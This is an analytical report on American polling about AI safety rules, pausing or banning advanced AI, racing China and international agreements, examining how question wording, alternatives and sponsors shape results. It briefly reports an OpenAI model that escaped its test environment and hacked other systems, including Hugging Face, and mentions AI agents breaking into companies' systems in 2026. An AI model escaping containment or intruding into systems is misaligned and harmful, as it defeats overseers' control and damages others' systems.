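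Support for safety rules is compatible with wanting a lead over China, because the lead depends on the speed of both countries. If American AI advances by 12 units a year and Chinese AI by 10, the gap grows by 2 units a year. Safety rules that cut the American pace to 10 would stop the gap from growing, but if export controls also cut the Chinese pace to 8, it would grow by 2 units a year again. A voter who expects such controls to work can therefore support safety rules without expecting to lose the lead. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63% thought exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China should be illegal, and 14% disagreed.

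People also rate safety higher when pollsters ask about the two goals separately. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. This helps explain why people favor safety when they have to choose, since many of those who pick it don't rate competition with China very highly.

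The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned a poll with a similar result in early 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that support for AI safeguards and for protecting copyright was more widespread than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The article's text includes no percentages or question wording. The coalition speaks for actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so it had a stake in the result. I'd therefore give this poll much less weight than AP-NORC's. It also didn't make respondents choose between the two views, which many people hold at once.

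### What the choice leaves out

Respondents face no consequences for choosing rules in a survey, such as losing a job to a Chinese competitor or waiting longer for a medical treatment. In an example from Pew's guide to writing questions, support for military action in Iraq fell by 25 points when the question mentioned casualties. A campaign against AI rules could make their drawbacks equally vivid, and the 80% support they get in a poll might shrink in the same way. Support might also grow if people heard about an AI disaster that weaker rules might allow, which none of these questions described.

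"Falling behind" can mean different things to different voters. One may picture American chatbots trailing Chinese ones by six months, while another pictures permanent inferiority in autonomous weapons, and both could accept "potentially ceding the lead." People do respond when the loss is concrete, as they did when Gallup and SCSP asked them to imagine that other nations already had autonomous weapons. Pollsters could get clearer answers by stating how far behind America would be, in what, and for how long.

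Many respondents may not have thought about the choice before the interviewer raised it. In September 2026, pollsters surveyed 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after a failed run for Congress in which the AI industry opposed him. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, but the Human Artistry Campaign calls AI "a vote-moving issue". Both groups want more control over AI, so the low ranking is more credible because it doesn't help the group that paid for the poll.

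Advocates also overstate support for rules as opposition to AI itself. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, opens by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Its evidence includes the Gallup, Fox and 2024 AI Policy Institute polls. But Gallup's respondents chose rules over maximum speed, and most of them also wanted America to be ahead.

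Support drops when pollsters ask about stopping AI development. Quinnipiac's respondents overwhelmingly backed safety standards, but only 30% thought American companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that its 2024 poll showed "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which covers a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, describes a majority for measures to deploy AI safely, as opposed to an outright ban or no regulation.

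People who want AI rules at home do not necessarily want to make them with other countries. In Fox's May 2026 poll, 80% put protecting the public first, but only 51% thought the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, and 49% preferred that it act independently.

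## Support for pausing AI and for international agreements

Journalists and advocates describe four different positions as support for slowing AI down: that AI is moving too fast, that development should halt temporarily until someone shows that AI is safe, that some kinds of AI should be permanently banned, and that the United States should make an agreement with other countries. Someone can hold one of these positions without the others. For example, a voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only better rules, while one who wants a halt may oppose an international agreement because they distrust foreign governments.

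About two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and a little over half favour working with other countries on AI rules. Support for a halt ranges from 12% to 67%, depending mainly on whether the poll offers a milder alternative.

### Thinking that AI is moving too fast

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults from its probability panel about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow reports that 64% said it was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was too slow. According to Ortutay and Sanders, 27% said it was about right.

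Other polls found similar results. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Fox News poll from January, in which 59% held this view, and a poll by The Economist and YouGov from October, in which 71% did. These figures aren't directly comparable because Fox asked about the "use" of AI and The Economist asked about its advance. In February, Pew Research Center found that 63% thought AI was moving too quickly and 16% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, Pew's share is 75%, which is higher than AP-NORC's seven months later. These polls are therefore poor evidence that opinion changed during 2026, even though AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer and the heads of the biggest developers then called for a slower pace.

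In YouGov's polling, fewer people wanted AI companies to slow down or stop than thought AI was advancing too quickly. Between 16 and 18 September, YouGov asked 2,051 adults for CBS News what American AI companies should do about the speed of their research. Hendrix reports that 43% wanted them to slow down, 12% to stop, 37% to keep the current pace and 7% to speed up. In total, 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 71% told YouGov two weeks later that AI was advancing too quickly.

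The October poll covered registered voters instead of all adults, which may explain part of the 16-point gap. The rest probably reflects people who dislike the pace of AI development but would let American companies continue, perhaps because they worry about China or doubt that companies would obey a pause.

### Temporary and permanent halts

The most detailed poll on halting advanced AI comes from the Future of Life Institute. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The institute released the poll alongside the statement, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, so it had a stake in the result.

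Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's survey of 2,000 adults, conducted by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of expert-level AI, which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description of superhuman AI mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". It also said that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, which probably made some respondents more cautious.

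In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 30% of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after developers confirm that they can control it and make it safe. For expert-level AI, the figures were 17% and 40%. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

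The 64% total that advocates usually quote for superhuman AI combines the 34% who want a temporary halt with the 30% who want a permanent ban. Scientific agreement that superhuman AI was safe should satisfy only the first group. Describing a more powerful technology also raised the share saying "never" by 13 points and lowered the share saying "wait" by 6 points.

In a separate set of questions, respondents rated several approaches one at a time, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, while 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. These ratings are weak evidence of firm preferences, because some respondents supported contradictory proposals. Among the AI and machine-learning workers in the sample, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was that group's most popular approach, so some of them must have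 supported both.

Bryson Gillette also found that 60% of respondents considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 83% for curing diseases. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of adults (64 + 60 − 100) supported an immediate pause and also saw foreign competition as a good reason to develop the technology. The firm didn't ask which mattered more to them.

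Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a similar figure from summer 2025. Of 1,509 adults, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure. The pause would last "until stronger regulations are in place", which is an easier condition to meet than proof of safety because Congress could meet it by passing a law. The question attributed the idea to "some experts", which may have raised support, and didn't mention China.

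In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported and 25% opposed a law proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The law would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Because the poll asked about both measures together, respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. The 68% therefore measures support for the combined proposal and doesn't show how many Americans want a permanent ban.

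Most Americans backed a pause on AI almost two years before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. YouGov's polls the following month found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% opposed, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own poll in response.

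People who want to slow AI and people who want to ban it seem to have similar motives. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) studied support for both measures in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a national survey from 2023. Seeing AI as risky and trusting the government predicted support for slowing development and for bans. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions. This fits the idea that a ban is a stronger version of what supporters of a slowdown already want, though shared motives don't show that the same people support both.

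### What happens when there is a middle option

Verasight's respondents did not have to weigh a pause against other policies. The AI Policy Institute tested a halt against alternatives in a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, according to its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The reported margin of error is 4.2 points, which is about the same as for a simple random sample of 540 people if the weights are right.

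Respondents chose between two of these three policies at a time, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording:

- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Ban.** Building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proves that such systems would be safe.
- **Mandatory standards.** Companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including ones that prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control.

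The institute calls the second policy an outright ban, but it is a temporary halt, similar to the pause the Future of Life Institute asked about.

| Choice | For the first | For the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Of the sample, 63% chose the ban over no regulation and 21% chose it over standards. Therefore at least 42% of the sample, or two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation, did not choose it over standards. Anyone who ranks the ban first should choose it in both comparisons, so at most 21% could rank it first, apart from sampling error and careless answers.

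The institute concludes that voters who chose the ban were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition, and the results support this for most of them. A halt is the voters' second choice. They would probably accept one if the only alternative in Congress were no regulation, but most would switch to binding standards if Congress offered those too. A halt still has more committed support than no regulation, which only 8% preferred to standards.

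The result may understate support for a halt, because the standards option describes safeguards that work. A voter who believes that nobody yet knows how to stop very powerful AI from evading human control could choose standards in order to get a halt. If that belief is right, a law requiring companies to prevent such evasion would forbid them to build very powerful AI.

Another question in the survey suggests that many voters would accept such a condition. The institute asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% (82 + 66 − 100) agreed with this and also preferred standards to the ban. The two answers are compatible because the ban would freeze AI at its present level, while the control condition would let companies keep improving their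 systems until those systems were about to overtake humans. But the agree-or-disagree question included no argument against the proposal, so the 82% probably includes people who would waver if they heard one.

Other polls on halting AI show the same drop when there is something milder to choose:

| Poll | Alternatives to a halt | For a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | None | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None | 64% |
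| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slow down, keep the current pace, move faster | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| CBS News and YouGov, September 2026 | Slow down, keep the current pace, speed up | 12% |

Respondents who can only accept or reject a halt probably compare it with what they think happens now, which is that companies do more or less as they like. That would explain why the two polls that stated no alternative had results so close to those of the poll that gave "no regulation" as the alternative.

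Quinnipiac and CBS both asked about stopping AI development in September 2026, and 30% chose it in Quinnipiac's poll, compared with 12% in CBS's. Quinnipiac's question said that companies would stop "until their safety can be evaluated", while the CBS option was to stop development, with no end date. The CBS figure may be the better guide to how many Americans want AI companies to stop altogether. Quinnipiac attached the same condition to slowing down, which 47% chose, so 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop until the systems' safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its result in the headline as Americans wanting to slow development "but not stop it", which describes most of these polls well.

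### Agreements with other countries

The AI Policy Institute also asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, as countries do for nuclear technology and aviation. It gave respondents an argument for each side, and 55% were in favour, 26% were opposed and 19% were unsure.

The 55% supported an agreement among friendly countries, with China outside it. The question's argument in favour was about "coordinating with allies", and its argument against was that American progress would slow down "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". China's absence makes the result more impressive in one way, since a majority accepted common rules after reading that China might ignore them. But the result doesn't show how many would support an agreement that included China.

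When unsure respondents are excluded, the AI Policy Institute's figure rises from 55% to 68%, 17 points above the share who favoured coordination in the May poll by Fox News (2026). The comparison with nuclear and aviation agreements may have reassured people, and Fox's alternative, acting independently, may appeal to Americans who have no particular view on AI.

Pollsters have rarely asked about an actual treaty. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed Americans after briefing them on AI, including some experts' fear that AI programs could become uncontrollable and others' view that this is an overreaction. The university's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities of both parties favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons.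 That treaty would cover one use of AI and leave countries free to race for more capable systems.

In a poll from 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Some of them may not oppose an agreement, though, because inspections are meant for partners who don't trust each other. Polling on the same treaty with and without inspections would show how much of the opposition comes from fear of cheating.

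### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

In RAND's spring 2025 survey, 78% of respondents rated the importance of having a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and 48% rated it 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*).

RAND then asked whom respondents would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. It listed these answers in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the named arrangements, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

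Sargent and colleagues see this as openness to international governance, even among people who think of AI as a national contest. That may be right, but their total combines two different arrangements. A public-private partnership could include only American organizations, such as the Pentagon and OpenAI. The "multinational partnership" option names no countries, and a respondent who imagined one with Britain and Japan might feel differently about one that included China. The question is also about who should run the systems, a bigger job than checking them.

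The analysis treats "none of the above" as no opinion, but some respondents may have meant it literally. People who trust nobody with very powerful AI, or who don't want anyone to build it, had no better answer. This group could be large, since Bryson Gillette found that one in five adults trust no one for guidance on AI safety.

Sargent and colleagues used the survey to estimate how each attitude changes the odds of picking an arrangement instead of "none of the above", holding age, income, sex and the other attitudes constant. Each extra point of concern about a Chinese lead, on the 0 to 10 scale, raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%. It made no detectable difference to the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

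Each extra point in how important people rated American leadership went with higher odds of choosing each named arrangement, including about 18% higher odds for a multinational partnership. Each extra point for monitoring went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership, compared with 12% for the US government. So people who want AI watched closely lean towards an international body, while people who worry about China lean towards American institutions. Many people have both concerns, which may be one reason so many chose none of the options.

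A few months later, the Future of Life Institute polled people on who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, offering different options. International scientific organisations came first, national regulatory agencies a close second, and the companies developing AI fourth. People may find scientists easier to trust than governments, but no international scientific organisation has the power to make a country stop developing AI.

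### Pausing alone or together with China

Pollsters don't appear to have asked both whether the United States should pause AI development if China does the same and whether it should pause even if China doesn't, which is the comparison that matters most for negotiations.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute. Each country's choice depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with the benefit of winning. The threshold for pausing is different when its rival pauses than when its rival races, so a country's willingness to pause could depend on what its rival does.

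In a simplified version with two equally capable countries, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster subtracts *C*. Each country that races adds a 15% chance of disaster, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and a racing country always beats a paused one.

- If China pauses, an American pause is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better when *C* is above about 2.3.
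- If China races, an American pause is worth −0.15*C* and racing is worth about 0.36 − 0.28*C*. Pausing is better only when *C* is above about 2.8.

An American who thinks a disaster would be 2.5 times as bad as winning would be good should therefore support a conditional pause and oppose a unilateral one. Someone who thinks it would be 4 times as bad should support both, and someone who thinks it would be equally bad should oppose both. Surveys about pausing AI can't distinguish these people because they don't specify what China would do.

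The omission also makes the results easy to criticize. Roussel and colleagues quote a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who argues that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a serious objection to pausing alone but a much weaker one to a pause that ends if China breaks it, and supporters of a pause can't show which kind the public has in mind.

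Taken literally, some polls asked about a unilateral slowdown. CBS and Quinnipiac asked about AI companies in the United States, and 55% and 77% of respondents, respectively, wanted them to slow down or stop. But respondents may have assumed that other countries would slow down too, or may not have thought about other countries at all. Goddard notes that respondents were split in the Politico Poll, whose question did mention falling behind. Swartz reports that a majority favored stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead, though rules are milder than a pause. Explicit support for a unilateral slowdown is therefore probably around half.

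There is no matching figure for a conditional slowdown. The nearest parallel is the Gallup and SCSP question about autonomous weapons, where opposition fell by about a third when respondents supposed that other nations had them. The University of Maryland's survey found that majorities of both parties support a treaty banning such weapons for everyone. Many Americans seem willing to go without these weapons as long as others do too. Since falling behind matters more with weapons than with most other uses of AI, the gap between support for unilateral and conditional restraint may be smaller for AI in general.

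Under the model, a conditional pause should be at least as popular as a unilateral one, because it removes the risk of falling behind. It may not be, since coordinating with other countries is less popular than domestic safety rules. A poll question about a joint pause would have to name China as the partner, which would remind people how little they trust its government. Some Americans who would support a slowdown by US companies might reject a deal with China, even though it would slow China too.

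## How wording and arguments change the answers

Naming China is only one wording choice that could change answers about a pause. In a 2018 survey experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several arguments by randomly assigning Americans to read different texts, then asking them about both racing China and cooperating with it.

### An arms-race experiment from 2018

For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2020), YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. YouGov drew a random sample of the population, then picked members of its own panel who matched that sample on key characteristics. Zhang and Dafoe registered nearly all their analysis in advance, which keeps researchers from searching the data until something looks significant.

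All respondents began with the same text, which appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. (GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was then part of Oxford University.) They read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and that both countries were investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Roughly a quarter of respondents read nothing further. The others each read one of these short news articles:

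- a nationalist article, which quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China;
- an arms-race warning, which quoted Elon Musk and argued that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- an appeal to common humanity, which gave the same warning about war but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

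Everyone then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The researchers gave joint work between American and Chinese labs and common safety standards as examples of cooperation. Each statement includes a drawback of its policy, which many of the 2026 polls on AI and China leave out.

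On average, Americans weakly agreed with both statements. The articles mostly made little difference, but the arms-race warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI.

That figure is hard to interpret. It comes from a chart, and the appendix, GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, has no table of the articles' effects to check it against. A percentage change in a rating also depends on how the researchers number the answers. For example, the same 0.27-point fall in the average answer would be 45% on a scale from −2 to 2 (from 0.6 to 0.33) but 7.5% on a scale from 1 to 5 (from 3.6 to 3.33).

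The 27% most likely means 0.27 points on a five-point scale, because the appendix gives the effects in the survey's other experiments in points. A drop that size would occur if 27 of every 100 readers moved down one step, say from "somewhat agree" to neutral, and the rest didn't change their answers. The effect is modest but probably real. About 435 people in each group gave a usable answer, and if their answers varied as much as usual for such scales (a standard deviation of about 1.1), the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.15 points. By the same calculation, the nationalist article could have raised support for military AI by 0.1 points without the researchers detecting it.

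The experiment also does not show how race framing itself affects people, because all the groups read that an arms race was beginning. The nationalist article repeated a message its readers had just seen, which may be why it had no measurable effect. It is unclear why Musk's warning of a catastrophic war had an effect while Hawking's did not. Readers may have responded to the person quoted or to the talk of common humanity, or the difference may be chance. GovAI reports no test of whether the two articles' effects differ.

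### Whether racing and cooperating are opposites

Americans' views on investing more in military AI were almost unrelated to their views on cooperating with China. The correlation between agreement with the two statements was −0.05. It would be close to −1 if people saw racing and cooperating as opposites. Among those who agreed that the United States should cooperate with China, 29% also agreed that it should invest more in military AI.

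GovAI suggests that the arms-race warning made people more likely to treat the two policies as mutually exclusive. The correlation between support for the two was −0.12 among people who read the warning and −0.06 among people who read no article. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

People who agree with whatever they read could be hiding some real opposition, since they make the two policies look more compatible than they are. The 29% figure limits how many of these people there can be. Anyone who agrees with everything must be among those who agreed with both statements, so they make up at most 29% of the sample. Suppose everyone either agrees or disagrees, a share *a* of the sample agrees with everything, and the rest split evenly on each statement. If *r* is the correlation in the whole sample, the correlation among the rest is

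*r* × (1 + *a*) − *a*.

With *r* = −0.05 and *a* = 0.29, that comes to −0.35. Even in this worst case, the correlation is far from −1.

Guessing is a bigger problem, because people with no opinion who answer more or less at random also produce a correlation near zero. In 2018, few Americans can have thought much about military AI. The result is good evidence that the public did not see racing and cooperating as opposites, but weaker evidence that many people had thought it through and wanted both.

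The same survey asked how likely the two countries are to be able to cooperate on various AI problems. The average answer ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy to 48% for making AI act in line with human values. In the trust dilemma with the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose, cooperating is the better choice once the chance of Chinese cooperation exceeds one third, and all of these averages are above that. But respondents were judging whether the countries can cooperate, and they might have given a lower figure for whether China would keep an agreement.

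### Newer tests of arguments about China

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports that support for limiting AI development fell after voters answered questions about China. In the May 2024 poll of 2,000 registered voters, 66% at first preferred policies that limit AI development, and 19% preferred policies that let Americans develop it as quickly as possible. The pollsters then told respondents that slowing down could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader, and asked whether that or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. In response, 43% chose China's leadership and 36% chose rapid American development. After another question, about trust in the Chinese Communist Party, the pollsters repeated the original one. Support for limits had fallen to 50%, and support for speed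 had risen to 33%.

Support for speed rose by 14 percentage points, which made the group about three quarters larger, though America's New Majority Project calls this a 14% increase.

The poll had no comparison group, because everyone answered the same questions in the same order. Some respondents may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that they should. Others may have repeated their first answer to look consistent. Between the two questions, the pollsters also gave an argument for speed but none for caution. A fairer test would put the questions about China first for a randomly chosen half of the sample.

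Even so, the final result is close to that of a separate poll. Among voters with an opinion, support for limits fell from 78% to 60%. In Napolitan News Service's March 2026 poll, whose question also warned that China might become the world leader, 57% of those with an opinion saw limited regulation as the bigger risk.

The persuasiveness of arguments for caution can also depend on the evidence they use. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its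 test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm found that the story made catastrophic risks seem plausible to people who had dismissed them as fearmongering.

These groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it can't attribute the whole difference to the story. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. This is the standard objection to a unilateral slowdown, but most of these men saw it as a reason to support a binding international agreement.

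*Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer 2024), an Oxford dissertation, reports a survey experiment in Taiwan about the island's semiconductor industry, which many Taiwanese hope protects them from a Chinese attack. People became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. If Americans reacted the same way to AI, describing it as a race with China would make them more willing to pay for a lead.

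That result may not carry over to the United States. Taiwan faces a threat of invasion, and its chip industry is a large part of its economy. The costs in the experiment were also economic. Someone who would accept higher prices to stay ahead of China might still reject weaker safety rules, the sacrifice at issue in American AI policy.

Experiments on the US-China rivalry have mostly measured feelings about companies and products. Zhang and Zu's poster, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, describes a pilot in which 199 Americans read about a technology and rated whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Foreign ownership lowered the rating by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation, with a margin of error of roughly 0.43. In a second version of the analysis, the effect was 0.39 points and not statistically significant. The pilot doesn't settle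 whether people rate a competitor's technology lower than a friendly country's, because the poster's table of averages and its regression give opposite results.

Reminders of the rivalry also affect people in China. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a randomised experiment in which reminding Chinese internet users of AI competition or American sanctions made them more willing to give private companies their data. Cheng (2026) describes an experiment, apparently also with Chinese respondents, in which signals of a technological threat to the nation made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system.

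None of these experiments randomly assigned some Americans to be told about a race with China and then asked whether they supported an AI pause or treaty. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* is closer in subject. It reports a randomised test, involving a crisis over self-improving Chinese AI, that asked 42 people from a Telegram channel to estimate US-China cooperation. With 21 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages would be about 30 points, so the results can at most suggest hypotheses.

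Arguments unrelated to China can also shift support for AI regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI. To show that arguments about China have a special influence on opinion, researchers would have to compare them with other arguments against regulation.

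### Changing the alternative and the order

Pollsters can also change a result without adding an argument. In its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The table lists the eight questions in questionnaire order.

| Question number | Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
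|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Government tests for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |
| 12 | Formal safety review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| 13 | Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| 14 | Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| 15 | Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| 16 | Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
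| 26 | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| 31 | Required safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |

Oversight won every time by at least 5 to 2, so the institute can fairly present the range as evidence that support survives changes in wording. But the questions also describe different policies, so the 19-point spread doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

Part of the difference in support may be an order effect, in which earlier questions change the answers to later ones, often by bringing something to mind. Between questions 16 and 26, respondents read that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, and said whether they agreed. The two questions after these statements had the highest support in the table, averaging about 75%, compared with 65% for the six before. Wording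 may also have raised support for these two questions, since question 26 compared oversight with a weak alternative, no regulation at all, and question 31 mentioned bad actors using AI as a weapon. Asking the questions in random order would have separated the effect of order from the effect of wording.

The AI Policy Institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which random parts of the sample see different versions of a question. But its detailed tables (2026) show 1,007 respondents for every paired comparison, including those about data centres, so the same people answered each version and could remember their earlier answers.

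Support for banning new data centres in the respondent's community depended heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose no rules. When the same people were offered data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety and security rules, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centres. Both questions described the ban in the same way.

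Many voters seem to rank a ban on local data centres second, as they do the temporary ban on more powerful AI. If respondents were consistent, two thirds of those who chose the ban over unregulated data centres (38 of 57) still chose it when regulated data centres were also an option, compared with a third for the ban on more powerful AI. Opposition to a local data centre seems firmer than opposition to more powerful AI.

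The same voters can look like supporters of racing or of caution, depending on which options a question pairs. The AI Policy Institute's list of questions shows that when respondents were asked which goal should have priority in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Question 14 presented a lighter touch as a way to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", and only 19% chose it. Most respondents supported pursuing national advantage by restricting AI, but not by freeing companies from review.

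Question 15 argued for a lighter touch without mentioning foreign competitors, and the result was almost the same, at 68% to 20% compared with 69% to 19%. Mentioning China as a reason for speed also made little difference in the two Fox News polls. A passing mention of rivals seems to influence people much less than a warning that America would lose its lead.

### Agreement bias and sponsors

Agreement bias, the tendency of some people to say yes whatever the question, matters much more for narrow majorities than for wide ones. If a share *a* of respondents always agrees and the rest split evenly, the total share agreeing will be *a* + 0.5(1 − *a*). If 10% of respondents always agreed, an even split would become 55%, the share who supported shared safety standards with other countries. It would take an implausible 64% to produce the 82% who told the AI Policy Institute that companies shouldn't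 build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it.

Sponsors influence polls by choosing the questions, the arguments and the results they publicise. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes restrictions on technology, criticised the survey that month in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), which points out that the survey's last slide identifies the rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats. One survey question asked respondents to choose between helping workers, even if that limited tech companies' profits, and giving companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Most people will choose to help workers when the alternative is described in terms of profits and lost jobs.

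ITIF is right about that question, but the objection doesn't apply to the whole survey. When Blue Rose asked about the current pace of AI, with neutral answer options, 57% said it was moving too fast, a little below the 63% Pew found a month earlier. ITIF complains that Blue Rose led with the 69% who expect superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful and buried the near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). A sponsor can mislead this way even when each question is fair, so it's worth reading a poll's full results before relying on its headline.

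Results are more credible when they go against the sponsor's argument. America's New Majority Project warns that limiting American AI may let China become the world leader, and it designed a poll to test that warning. The poll still found more support for limits than for rapid development, which the group acknowledges in its summary is "a minority position".

### Answers that survive rewording

The preference for safety over speed held up in the hardest test, a conjoint experiment. In this type of survey, researchers invent policies, set their features at random and ask people to choose between pairs. Respondents can't agree with everything, and the researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Their policies promoted either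 innovation or safety, relied on either government or companies, and were either national or international. Respondents read about benefits and risks of AI before choosing.

Respondents chose policies that promoted safety about 56% of the time and policies that promoted innovation about 44% of the time, a 12-point gap. These figures include pairs in which both policies had the same goal, so the goal couldn't affect the choice. If the researchers set each policy's features independently, half the pairs were like this, and the safety policy must have won about 62% of the time in the other half (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 62% = 56%). That is a clear majority, but far below the 80% in polls that ask only about safety and speed. The preference was among the strongest in the United States.

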